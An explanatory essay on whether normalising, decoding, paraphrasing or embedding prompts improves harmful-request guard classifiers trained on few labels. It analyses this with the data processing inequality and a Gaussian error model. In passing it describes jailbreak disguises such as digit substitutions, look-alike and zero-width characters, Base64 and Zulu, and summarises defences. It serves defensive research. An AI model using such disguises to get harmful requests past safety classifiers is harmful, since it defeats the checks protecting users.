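# Whether transforming the input before a harmful-request classifier improves accuracy when labelled data are limited

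## Harmful-request classifiers and transformations of their input

A harmful-request classifier scores prompts for harmful intent before they reach a language model, and blocks or flags those whose score passes a threshold. Many developers call it a guard model. Companies run one alongside a chatbot because safety training alone doesn't stop every jailbreak (a prompt written to get a harmful request past the model's safeguards). Some designers first apply an input transformation, such as replacing odd characters with ordinary ones or having a second model rewrite the text, and then classify the result.

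Transforming a prompt before classifying it could improve accuracy when only a few labelled prompts are available for training. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a transformation can't make an ideal classifier more accurate, because no processing adds information about the label. This doesn't rule out an improvement for a classifier trained on a few hundred examples, which is far from ideal.

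A student might type the harmless question "H0w do I ba1ance the equati0n for rusting ir0n?", with digits in place of some letters. Because such substitutions appear mostly in attacks, a classifier might score the raw prompt 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is above a refusal threshold of 0.3. If a normalising step first restores the ordinary spelling, the score drops to 0.02 and the student gets an answer instead of a refusal. (The scores are invented.) Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses chemistry to explain what its classifiers should allow and block. Claude should help with college chemistry homework but should not help anyone synthesise Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

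### Why labels are scarce

When a new attack appears, few examples of it are available. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security company Sangfor used to update its guard model by hand. One team discovered an attack, analysts triaged it, annotators labelled fresh data, and engineers retrained the model. Each threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the company handled three or four a month. The automated system that replaced this process needs a written description of a new jailbreak technique and at least 30 examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested defences that had observed only one example of each jailbreak strategy.

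Ming and colleagues also distinguish familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, such as a harmful request in classical Chinese, from new harm in ordinary words, such as requests for help with gambling that the guard model had never learned to catch. Transforming the input might undo an unfamiliar form, but it can do very little about a category of harm that no label covers.

Labelling is slow and requires people who know the policy well. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. The team found the boundaries between categories inherently subjective. They held regular calibration sessions with annotators and still had to search for mislabelled examples. Some categories were also rare, with self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. An annotator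 reading prompts at random would have to read nearly 6,000, on average, to find one hateful threat.

How scarce labels are depends on what counts as a label. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic prompts that a model generates from written rules, and Sangfor's system expands its 30 or so examples into about 4,000. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that reads a written policy directly, partly for developers who lack enough samples of each risk, though OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. The scarce labels are therefore those that a competent person has confirmed. Synthetic labels can supplement them, but Markov and colleagues found that a large volume of noisy synthetic data made their classifier worse once they had plenty of real labels.

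### The transformations

| Transformation | What happens to the prompt | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Character normalisation | Standard characters replace look-alike letters, digits that stand for letters, and invisible characters | Fixed |
| Decoding | A routine recognises an encoding such as Base64 or Morse code and writes out the plain text | Fixed |
| Retokenisation | The tokeniser cuts the text into different, usually shorter, tokens (the chunks a language model processes) | Fixed or randomised |
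| Translation | A translation model renders the prompt in a language that the classifier's training data cover well | Learned |
| Paraphrasing | A language model rewrites the prompt in other words | Learned, usually randomised |
| Reduction to intent | A language model states in one plain sentence what the user wants | Learned, often randomised |
| Encoding | A pretrained model turns the text into a list of numbers, which the classifier reads in place of the words | Learned |

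A fixed transformation follows hand-written rules and always gives the same output for the same prompt. A learned transformation has parameters trained on data other than the classifier's labelled examples. If designers tune the transformation on those examples, it becomes part of the classifier, and they are again training one big model on few examples. A randomised transformation can give different outputs for the same prompt. Many transformations are both learned and randomised, such as a paraphrasing model that samples its words.

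*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) illustrates the kinds of disguise that normalisation has to undo. It tests detectors of prompt injection, a related attack in which text tries to override an application's instructions. The attacks are disguised with digits in place of letters, look-alike characters from other alphabets, and invisible zero-width characters. Decoding and translation address heavier disguises, and *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a study of guard models that keep learning after deployment, gives a reason to try them. It reports that its guard models adapted notably more slowly to Base64 and Zulu prompts than to simpler attacks, and often levelled off at a lower success rate.

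Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried retokenisation and paraphrasing. A standard tokeniser builds tokens by merging small pieces into larger ones. They used BPE-dropout, which skips a random share of those merges, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". This is meant to disrupt attacks that depend on an exact sequence of tokens while keeping ordinary text legible. For paraphrasing, they had ChatGPT rewrite the prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words and a limit of 100 tokens, which discards most of a long prompt. In rare cases, ChatGPT answered a harmless instruction instead of rewriting it, so the next model did not receive a paraphrase.

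*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same but the model's response changes with the wording. Its method trains the language model itself to refuse both the original request and the reworded one. Reducing a prompt to its intent rests on the same idea, but aims for that result by removing the wording before classification.

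Encoding text as numbers is a transformation, though few designers would think of it as one. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) feeds sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the text, to a conventional classifier trained on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 benign prompts. *Rapid Response* includes a defence that applies logistic regression to the same kind of input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead applies a linear classifier to the internal activations of the language model being protected. Large guard models, by contrast, do their own encoding. *GLiGuard* (2026) compares its small model, which has 0.3 billion parameters, with guard models of 7 to 27 billion.

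### Retrained and frozen classifiers

Here x is a prompt, y is its label, T is the transformation and f is the classifier. A designer can retrain the classifier by fitting f to pairs (T(x), y), or use a frozen classifier already fitted to the original pairs (x, y) and apply T only when scoring new prompts. Both approaches score a new prompt as f(T(x)), which is probably why people confuse the two.

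If a classifier has learned only from English prompts, translating a Zulu prompt into English will very likely improve its accuracy, because the input then resembles its training data. Translation would help even if the classifier had learned from a million English prompts, so the gain has no particular connection with a shortage of labels. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) treats such gains as trivially expected and sets them aside. It studies the harder case, where training and test prompts come from the same distribution and the designer trains the classifier on the processed prompts.

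Much of the early evidence on text comes from transforming the input to frozen models. Jain and colleagues put their paraphraser in front of existing chat models, not classifiers. On Vicuna-7B, it reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack string attached. This makes paraphrasing a useful defence against that attack, but the result provides very little evidence about how many labels a classifier needs.

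Data augmentation is a third procedure, and it can be confused with transforming the classifier's input. The designer adds transformed copies of labelled examples to the training set, each with its original label, but at run time the classifier reads the prompt as the user typed it. Peng and colleagues did something close to this when they had a language model generate 1,000 variants for each jailbreak strategy. Sangfor's system also augments its data, by applying the style of a new jailbreak to requests that already have labels. Like normalisation and paraphrasing, augmentation assumes that the transformation doesn't change the correct label. However, good results from augmentation are not evidence for transforming the input at run time, and may even suggest that doing so is unnecessary.

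### Measuring the errors

The true positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt raises both rates, so neither is enough on its own to judge how well the classifier separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the classifier gets right, looks like a sensible way to combine them. It fails badly when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 100,000 prompts arrive and 100 of them are harmful:

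| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.90% | undefined |
| True positive rate 90%, false positive rate 1% | 90 | 999 | 98.99% | 8% |
| True positive rate 90%, false positive rate 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 99.89% | 47% |

The program that flags nothing has higher accuracy than even a classifier that catches nine in ten harmful prompts and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, accounts for false alarms, but it depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict a model's misbehaviour before it happens, computes precision assuming that 8% of cases are bad. At that prevalence, the same classifier in the middle row would have a precision of about 89% instead of 8%.

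Operators therefore tend to fix an acceptable false positive rate and measure how many attacks the classifier catches at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues set some of their thresholds so that the system refused 0.1% of prompts in WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The measured false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a tidy set of written instructions. At those thresholds, one detector flagged about 12% to 27% of real user prompts, depending on which language model's activations it read. Transforming the input also shifts the classifier's scores. If a designer adds a transformation and keeps the old threshold, the classifier may catch more attacks only because it flags more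 prompts overall. A fair comparison resets the threshold to keep the false positive rate equal.

Many papers instead report F1, a single number that combines precision with the true positive rate. As with any summary score, a high F1 on a convenient test set may not carry over to harder prompts. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data misclassified roughly a third of harmless prompts on security topics, though they had chosen those prompts to provoke mistakes.

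### Three parts of the error

Let R(f) be the error of the trained classifier on new prompts. Let R* be the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could reach on that input if the true distribution were known, and let R(F) be the lowest error within the family of models F that the designer is willing to train. Then

R(f) = R* + [R(F) − R*] + [R(f) − R(F)].

The Bayes error comes from ambiguity in the prompts. Two people can send identical words for different reasons, and no classifier that reads only the words can tell them apart. The middle term comes from the limits of the model family. For example, a classifier that only counts words must give the same score to any two prompts that contain the same words in a different order. The last term, the estimation error, comes from learning from a finite sample. The same split holds if missed attacks count more than false alarms, as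 a designer would surely want when harmful prompts are rare.

The argument against transformation is that it can't lower R*, the lowest error any classifier could achieve, and may raise it, because T can map a harmful prompt and a harmless one to the same output. The argument for transformation is mostly about estimation error, which a good transformation reduces by leaving the classifier less to learn. Both arguments can be right. The two sides are more likely to misunderstand each other about error due to the choice of model family, since decoding Base64 may help a simple classifier learn a pattern but do nothing for a large guard model that can already read Base64. Turgeman and Tirer exclude this error from their theory by studying a classifier that converges to the ideal one as the sample grows.

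Whether a transformation reduces total error can depend on the number of labels, as an example with invented numbers shows. With 200 labels, a classifier on raw prompts might have a Bayes error of 2%, plus 1% from the limits of its model family and 7% from estimation, for a total of 10%. A transformation that raises the Bayes error to 3% but cuts the estimation error to 3% would reduce the total to 7%. With 100,000 labels, the estimation errors might shrink to 0.5% for raw prompts and 0.2% for transformed ones, and the raw prompts would then have the lower total error, 3.5% against 4.2%.

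*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports the F1 of a classifier on embeddings as its training set grows. With embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 is 79.3 at 100 samples, 81.6 at 1,000 and 83.6 on the full set. With Mistral-7B, it rises from 74.7 at 100 samples to 83.1 on the full set. F1 isn't an error rate and the full set is finite, but having only 100 labelled samples seems to lower this classifier's F1 by at least 4 points with Llama and 8 with Mistral, even after a pretrained model has encoded the input.

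## The case against: processing cannot add information about the label

The case against transforming prompts starts from the fact that a transformed prompt, z = T(x), offers no further evidence about the label y to anyone who already has the original prompt x. Information theorists write this relationship as the chain y → x → z. The arrows need not stand for causes, so the chain holds whether a malicious intention produced the prompt or an annotator read the prompt and then chose its label.

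### The data processing inequality

Mutual information measures how far one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about the label is its entropy, H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 1 bit when harmful and benign prompts are equally common and less when one class dominates. H(y | x) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the prompt. The mutual information is the difference:

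I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x).

It equals H(y) if the prompt always settles the label, and zero if the prompt has nothing to do with the label. For any chain y → x → z, the data processing inequality is

I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y).

The proof is short. The chain rule for mutual information splits what x and z jointly reveal about y in two ways:

I(x; y) + I(z; y | x) = I(z; y) + I(x; y | z).

The second term on the left is zero, because z adds no information about y once x is known. The information lost in processing is therefore I(x; y | z), which can't be negative. This is the information about the label that a reader who has seen only the transformed prompt could still gain from the original.

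However, a transformation can lower the mutual information without changing any of the ideal classifier's decisions, so the claim about accuracy needs a separate theorem.

### From information to accuracy

Let R*(x) be the Bayes error on raw prompts and R*(z) the Bayes error on transformed ones. The theorem is that R*(x) ≤ R*(z).

Suppose g is the best possible rule for transformed prompts. Applying the transformation first turns g into a rule for raw prompts, f(x) = g(T(x)), which makes the same decisions and therefore has the same error, R*(z). The best rule for raw prompts is at least as good as f, so the transformation cannot lower the best achievable error. The argument also holds if a missed attack counts fifty times as much as a false alarm. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, state the result for any non-negative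 loss function.

Another proof shows where the extra errors come from. The ideal classifier gives each prompt its more probable label, so it errs whenever the less probable label is the true one:

R*(x) = Σ min[p(x, harmful), p(x, benign)], summed over all prompts.

Turgeman and Tirer compare this sum before and after processing. Their proof is similar to an earlier one in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019). When T maps several prompts to one output, their probabilities add up separately for each label, and the error for the group is the smaller of the two totals. This error can't be less than the sum of the prompts' separate errors. It equals that sum if the same label is more likely for every prompt in the group, and it is higher if one label is more likely for some prompts and the other label for the rest. For example, a paraphraser might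 write "The user asks how to pick a lock" both for someone shut out of their own flat and for someone who mentions that the neighbours are on holiday.

### Randomised and pretrained paraphrasers

The theorem still holds when the paraphraser is randomised, although g(T(x)) is then no longer a single rule on x. Let z = T(x, u), where u is a random seed that the system draws independently of the prompt and its label. For any fixed seed, g(T(x, u)) is an ordinary rule on raw prompts. The randomised system's error is the average over all seeds, and at least one seed does no worse than that average. Fixing that seed gives a rule on raw prompts that is at least as accurate as the randomised system. The same argument applies to a system that takes a vote over ten paraphrases.

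The argument also holds when a pretrained language model rewrites the prompt, even though the model was trained on vastly more text than the classifier and may replace an obscure slang term for a drug with the drug's ordinary name. The model's parameters are the same whatever the label of this particular prompt, so its output depends on the label only through the prompt. Turgeman and Tirer make this point about images. Their denoiser was trained on 15,000 clean images outside the classifier's training set, and the chain from label to noisy image to denoised image still holds. Outside text can help only a classifier that lacks the exact probability that a prompt containing the slang term is harmful, which an ideal classifier has by definition.

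The chain no longer holds if the transformation receives evidence that the classifier doesn't. For example, a model that summarises the user's intent from a whole conversation can supply facts missing from the last message. A fair comparison would give the classifier the whole conversation too. The chain also doesn't hold if annotators label a sampled paraphrase instead of the original prompt, because the label then depends on the paraphrase's wording.

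### When a transformation loses nothing

A transformation loses nothing if, given the transformed prompt, the original tells nothing more about the label:

p(y | x) = p(y | T(x)) for every prompt x.

Statisticians call such a T(x) a sufficient statistic. Györfi and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable loss stays the same under every loss function if and only if T(x) is sufficient.

Invertible transformations meet the condition because x can be recovered from T(x). *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) proves that they leave the Bayes error unchanged for continuous data, and the same is true of text. Encoding every prompt in Base64 would therefore not change an ideal classifier's accuracy, although it would probably severely reduce the accuracy of many real ones.

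The amount of detail a transformation removes is also a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022) describes an experiment on two overlapping classes of points in a plane, where the best possible accuracy was about 69%. Replacing each coordinate with its sign collapsed all the data onto four points, yet three different classifiers kept their accuracy, because the sign of the first coordinate was enough to tell the classes apart. Replacing each coordinate with its cosine reduced all three to 50%, no better than guessing, because a number and its negative have the same cosine, so the transformation erased the sign.

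A transformation can leave the Bayes error unchanged without keeping all the information. Liu and colleagues point out that many non-invertible and even random transformations do this. In the extreme case, T could output only the ideal classifier's decision, harmful or benign, without changing the Bayes error. But an operator who later wanted fewer false alarms could not use that output to reduce them, because it no longer distinguishes a borderline prompt from a blatant one.

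A designer worried about losing evidence can give the classifier both the original input and the transformed one. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) treats the map from x to the pair (x, T(x)) as safe for any T, since the pair still contains x. However, the classifier may need more labels to learn from this larger input.

### An example with two cues

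Suppose harmful and benign prompts are equally common and a classifier receives only two cues. A content cue, such as a mention of a dangerous procedure, appears in 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of benign ones. Odd spelling appears in 30% of harmful prompts and 2% of benign ones. Within each class, the cues are independent. These numbers are invented. The table gives each combination as a percentage of all prompts.

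| Content cue | Odd spelling | Harmful | Benign | Best label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12.0 | 0.2 | Harmful | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 28.0 | 9.8 | Harmful | 9.8 |
| No | Yes | 3.0 | 0.8 | Harmful | 0.8 |
| No | No | 7.0 | 39.2 | Benign | 7.0 |
| Total | | 50.0 | 50.0 | | 17.8 |

With both cues, the Bayes error is 17.8%. Normalisation restores ordinary spelling, which removes the spelling cue and merges the rows in pairs. Merging the two rows with the content cue does not raise the error, because most prompts in both are harmful. Merging the two rows without it does, because oddly spelled prompts with no content cue are mostly harmful, and normalisation mixes them into a much larger group that is mostly benign. The best available rule now treats the whole group as benign. Among the oddly spelled prompts, it misses the harmful ones (3.0% of all prompts) but no longer wrongly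 flags the benign ones (0.8%), so the Bayes error rises by 2.2 percentage points to 20%. The mutual information falls from 0.361 bits to 0.278.

The spelling cue affects the Bayes error only if it is fairly strong. A prompt without the content cue is four times as likely to be benign as harmful, so odd spelling changes the decision only if it is more than four times as common in harmful prompts as in benign ones. If odd spelling appeared in 10% of benign prompts instead of 2%, it would be only three times as common in harmful prompts. Normalisation would still discard information, but the Bayes error would be 20% with or without it.

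The loss is much worse than 2.2 points for an operator who tolerates few false alarms. Before normalisation, flagging only the prompts with both cues gives a false positive rate of 0.4% and catches 24% of harmful prompts. After normalisation, flagging every prompt with the content cue would give a false positive rate of 20%. Getting back to 0.4% would mean flagging one in fifty of those prompts at random, which would catch 1.6% of the harmful ones. The size of this gap depends on the invented numbers, but a cue that is rare in benign prompts is especially useful when the false positive rate must be low.

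Györfi and colleagues show that, for a broad class of loss functions, a transformation raises the lowest achievable loss by at most a constant times the square root of the information it loses. For an error rate, the limit is √(Δ/2), where Δ is the lost information in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). In the two-cue example, this guarantees only that the Bayes error rises by no more than 17 points, although the actual rise is 2.2. To guarantee in advance a rise of less than one point, a designer would have to show that the transformation loses under 0.0003 bits, which seems hopeless for real prompts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, note that mutual information is notoriously difficult to estimate when the data have many dimensions.

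Györfi and colleagues also construct a statistical test of whether a transformation is lossless. Under mild conditions, the test eventually stops making mistakes as the sample grows, with probability one. It divides the possible values of x, y and T(x) into small cells and counts the examples in each. If the prompt had ten numerical features and the transformed prompt five, cutting every range in half would give up to 65,536 cells, and 300 labelled examples could occupy fewer than one in 200 of them. A designer who is short of labels therefore can't rely on this test, and has to judge from knowledge of the task whether odd spelling, say, is evidence of harm.

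### Letting the classifier learn the transformation

The theorem is about ideal classifiers, but a similar argument applies to real ones. A large neural network can represent f(T(x)) for almost any useful T. If reading "0" as "o" helps, the network can learn to do so from raw prompts, along with exceptions such as the zeros in a phone number. A hand-written normaliser applies its rule everywhere and discards the odd spelling without checking whether it matters. If the network can learn any useful transformation, there is no reason to impose one by hand.

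Turgeman and Tirer, whose paper is about when processing helps, call training a deep network directly on raw data "a natural approach". They also observe that the data processing inequality applies inside the network. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone, so information about the label can only stay the same or shrink. The layers can still be useful, because training penalises wrong predictions and so discourages the network from discarding anything relevant to the label. A transformation that the designer fixes in advance gets no such correction, so the practical argument is only against processing that somebody chose without looking at the labels.

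This argument is hard to answer when labels are plentiful but much weaker when they are few, because a network that could represent the right transformation may not find it from 300 examples. This problem arises even in research that relies on the theorem. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) studies website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses which site someone is visiting from the pattern of their encrypted traffic. The paper uses the Bayes error as a limit on how well any eavesdropper could do. Since no transformation improves the Bayes error, an estimate from the complete traffic records would be valid whatever features the eavesdropper extracted. In practice, that estimate converges too slowly to be useful, so the paper works with extracted features. According to the paper, this is also why researchers in the field typically built their attacks on features instead of raw traffic.

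### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares R*(x) and R*(z) on the same population of prompts. If users or attackers write differently once a transformation is in place, the two quantities describe different populations, and the proof no longer establishes which is lower. A shortage of labels doesn't cause this, and collecting more wouldn't stop attackers from adapting. But the two problems often occur together, because labels are scarcest when an attack is new, and the first 30 examples may not represent what attackers send next.

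The theorem also assumes that the classifier can compute any function of the prompt. An encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, as Xu and colleagues point out, but only for a reader who can break the cipher. The assumption can fail with any number of labels, but it is more likely to fail when labels are scarce, because designers then tend to choose small models, such as logistic regression, that can't compute much by themselves.

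The theorem assumes that the classifier has access to the true distribution, which is never the case when labels are few. In the two-cue example, raw prompts have an advantage only if the classifier has learned that odd spelling without the content cue usually means harm. Only 3.8% of prompts have this combination, so there is a 46% chance that a random sample of 20 labelled prompts contains no example of it to learn from. With 20 yes-or-no cues instead of two, there would be over a million combinations, and a classifier that treated each one separately would have no examples of most of them. The theorem does not limit the errors caused by this lack of examples, and Turgeman and Tirer prove, for a simple model of the data, that a suitable transformation can reduce them at any finite number of labels.

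## The case for: fewer dimensions to estimate from few labels

A classifier that learns from examples must estimate something about every feature it reads, including features that have nothing to do with harm. When examples are few, each estimate is a little wrong, and the errors add up across features. A transformation that removes irrelevant features also removes the errors from estimating them. Turgeman and Tirer formalize this idea as a theorem, using a model simple enough to calculate the classifier's error with and without the transformation.

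### Two classes and two estimated means

In their model, each input x is a list of d numbers. For a prompt, the list might be an embedding. The two classes, which could be benign and harmful, are equally common, and each forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points (a Gaussian distribution). The centre, or mean, of one cloud is at −μ and that of the other is at μ. Within a class, every number varies independently with the same standard deviation, σ. The separation between the classes is

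S = ‖μ‖²/σ²,

where ‖μ‖ is half the distance between the two means. If S = 2.25, then ‖μ‖ is 1.5 standard deviations and the means are 3 standard deviations apart.

The ideal classifier assigns each new point to the class with the nearer mean. It errs when noise pushes a point past the plane halfway between the means, which happens with probability Q(√S), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. This probability, called the Bayes error, is 6.7% for S = 2.25.

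A real classifier doesn't know the class means and has to estimate them. Turgeman and Tirer study one that averages the N labelled examples of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. They chose it because it is a strong classifier for this model. It has the same form as the ideal classifier and converges to it as N grows, and no unbiased estimate of the means is more precise than the average. If a transformation helps even this classifier, it may also help weaker ones.

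The transformation is a linear map, z = Ax, from d numbers to a smaller number, k. It satisfies two conditions:

AAᵀ = I and ‖Aμ‖ = ‖μ‖.

The first means A keeps k perpendicular directions at their original scale and drops the rest. The second means A preserves the whole distance between the class means. The designer then retrains the classifier on the transformed examples.

The classes differ only along the line between their means, so the dropped directions contain no evidence about the label. The map therefore leaves S unchanged and the Bayes error at 6.7%. This is consistent with the theorem that processing can't lower the Bayes error, so any improvement has to come from reducing estimation error.

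That error can be very large. Each coordinate of a mean estimated from N examples has a random error with variance σ²/N, so in d dimensions the squared distance between the estimated and true means averages dσ²/N. With 2,000 dimensions and 100 examples per class, an estimated mean is typically about 4.5 standard deviations from the true one, although the true means of the two classes are only 3 standard deviations apart. The classifier still beats guessing because nearly all of this error is in directions unrelated to the difference between the classes, and its effects on a new point mostly cancel. The typical distance falls to 3.2 standard deviations if 1,000 dimensions are kept and to 1 if 100 are kept.

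A two-dimensional illustration in the paper shows the same effect. With 30 training examples, dropping the irrelevant dimension reduced the distance between the estimated and true means from 0.46 to 0.39 for one class and from 0.44 to 0.38 for the other. The distance between the two estimated means fell only slightly, from 4.04 to 4.01.

### The error formula

The classifier's decision depends on the sign of a single number, the difference between a new point's squared distances to the two estimated means. That number is a sum of d independent contributions, one per coordinate, so in high dimensions it is close to normally distributed. Turgeman and Tirer work out its mean and variance, and dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the error. With N examples of each class,

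error ≈ Q( √S / √(1 + 1/N + d/(2SN) + d/(4SN²)) ).

After the transformation, the data still follow the same model with the same S, so the formula for the error is the same, with k in place of d.

If the expression under the lower square root were 1, the error would be the Bayes error. The other three terms come from learning on a finite sample. The table gives their values for S = 2.25 and 100 examples per class.

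| Term | Where it comes from | 2,000 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise in the new point along the line between the means | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/N | Errors in the estimated means along that line | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| d/(2SN) | Noise in the new point, in every direction, multiplied by errors in the estimated means | 4.444 | 2.222 | 0.222 |
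| d/(4SN²) | Squared errors in the estimated means | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Sum | | 5.48 | 3.24 | 1.23 |
| Error | | 26.1% | 20.2% | 8.8% |

Almost all of the avoidable error comes from the third term. A new point has random values in 2,000 directions, and so do the errors in the estimated means. Sometimes the two line up by chance, and the point seems closer to the wrong class. Each extra direction makes this more likely, whether or not it is related to the label.

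The number of dimensions appears only in the last two terms, and both get smaller when k replaces d. The fraction inside Q therefore gets larger, so the transformation reduces the error for every S above zero and every finite N. As N grows, all the terms except the first approach zero with or without the transformation, so both errors approach 6.7% and the gain approaches zero.

The proof covers only the approximate errors. The approximation is off by an amount of order 1/√d for raw data and 1/√k for transformed data. When the sample is so large that the gain is smaller than this, the proof doesn't guarantee that the true error falls. With 100 examples per class and thousands of dimensions, the gain is much too large for this to matter.

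The formula also shows how many labels the transformation saves. Its main term depends on d/N, so halving the number of dimensions reduces error about as much as doubling the number of labels. The raw classifier would need about 200 examples per class to match the 20.2% error that 100 examples achieve in 1,000 dimensions, and about 1,900 to match the 8.8% that they achieve in 100 dimensions. If each label takes an expert a minute, labelling 100 examples per class takes about three hours, and labelling 1,900 per class takes more than sixty.

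### How the gain changes with the number of labels

Turgeman and Tirer measure the gain as the percentage by which the transformation reduces the error, which they call its efficiency. A fall from 20% to 15% is a gain of 25%. The formula gives these values for S = 2.25:

| Examples per class | Error, 2,000 dimensions | Error, 1,000 dimensions | Gain from halving | Error, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
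| 10 | 41.4% | 38.1% | 8% | 20.9% |
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% | 22% | 8.8% |
| 250 | 18.4% | 13.8% | 25% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 8.8% | 18% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 3% | 6.7% |

The gain from halving the dimensions rises and then falls as the number of labelled examples grows. With no labels, both classifiers perform at chance, so the gain is zero. With ten examples per class, the estimated means are so poor that removing half of the irrelevant directions still leaves far too many. The relative gain peaks at around 240 examples per class and then declines as the raw classifier catches up. The gain in percentage points peaks earlier, at around 85 examples per class.

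The value of a transformation therefore depends on how the number of labels compares with the number of dimensions that remain, and fewer labels do not always increase it. Ten examples per class are too few for 1,000 dimensions, but going down to 100 dimensions cuts the error from 41.4% to 20.9%. A designer with very few labels needs a drastic transformation, which is also the kind most likely to discard useful information.

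In the paper's extended analysis, if the transformation always divides the number of dimensions by the same factor, the number of examples at which it helps most is proportional to k/S, both when S is very small and when it is very large. Data with more dimensions or weaker separation therefore need more labels to reach the peak gain. With plenty of labels, the gain is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions removed and inversely proportional to the number of labels.

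### Unequal classes

Labelled sets of harmful requests often contain far more benign prompts than harmful ones. Turgeman and Tirer model this imbalance with N training examples from the larger class and γN from the smaller, where γ is between 0 and 1, and new points drawn equally from both. With fewer examples, the estimated mean of the smaller class lies further from the true mean and so, on average, further from every new point. This biases the classifier towards the larger class, so it misses attacks if the smaller class is the harmful one.

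Their formula for this case has a separate term for each class, and an example shows how strong the bias can be. Suppose a designer has 800 benign and 200 harmful examples in 2,000 dimensions, with S = 2.25 again. The classifier misses 43.6% of harmful points and wrongly flags 3.8% of benign ones, for an average error of 23.7%. In 1,000 dimensions, it misses 25.1% and wrongly flags 5.2%, for an average of 15.1%. Halving the dimensions therefore cuts the average error by 36%, compared with 23% for a designer with 500 examples of each class.

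This agrees with the paper's finding that the gain is larger when the classes are less equal. But an operator could remove most of the bias without any transformation by lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt. With the threshold set so that both classes have about the same error rate, the average error in this example would be 16.6% on raw data and 12.5% on transformed data, a gain of 25%, which is close to the gain for equal classes. Operators who already choose their threshold to meet a target false positive rate should expect little extra benefit from the transformation when their labels are unbalanced.

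The proof for unequal classes needs more conditions than the proof for equal classes. It requires S to be at most 1. If the smaller class has less than about 16% as many examples as the larger, it also requires a minimum sample size, which is usually tiny. At a ratio of one to ten, three examples of the larger class are enough. A second result guarantees a gain for any S once the sample is large enough.

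### Why the largest gain rises with separation

Turgeman and Tirer prove that the transformation's highest gain across sample sizes increases with S, so it is larger when the classes are easier to tell apart. When the transformation halves 2,000 dimensions, the formula puts this peak at about 10% for S = 0.5625 and about 25% for S = 2.25. With many labels, however, the transformation helps more when the classes are harder to tell apart. In the simulation described below, with 10,000 labels split equally, the gain is around 6% for S = 0.5625 and around 5% for S = 2.25.

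This is probably because the gain is measured relative to the total error, and a transformation can reduce only the part that comes from estimation. For S = 0.5625, the raw classifier's error at the peak is about 34% and the Bayes error is 22.7%, so only a third of the raw error comes from having too few examples. For S = 2.25, the raw error at the peak is about 18% and the Bayes error is 6.7%, so nearly two thirds does.

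Turgeman and Tirer conclude in their conference slides that processing can be especially useful for "high quality" data when labels are scarce. For harmful requests, it would therefore help most in categories where a careful reader could easily tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but the classifier has seen too few labelled examples. It would help much less where the policy is vague, because no transformation can settle cases on which two trained annotators disagree.

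### Learning the map without labels

The map A has to preserve the line between the class means, and a designer who already knew that line would hardly need labels. Turgeman and Tirer show that unlabelled data can reveal it. In their model, the average of xxᵀ over all points is

Σ = σ²I + μμᵀ.

The points have a mean square of σ² + ‖μ‖² along the line between the class means, where the distance between the classes adds to the ordinary noise, and only σ² in every perpendicular direction. The unlabelled points therefore spread out most along this line. Power iteration finds its direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the estimated Σ and rescaling the result. The designer makes this direction the first row of A and fills the other k − 1 rows with any perpendicular directions. The labelled examples then show which end of the line is harmful, which power iteration can't determine.

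The improvement therefore comes from a large collection of unlabelled points that the transformed classifier benefits from and the raw classifier never uses. A designer could also, for example, train a classifier on the labelled and unlabelled points together, but the theorem doesn't compare the transformation with that alternative.

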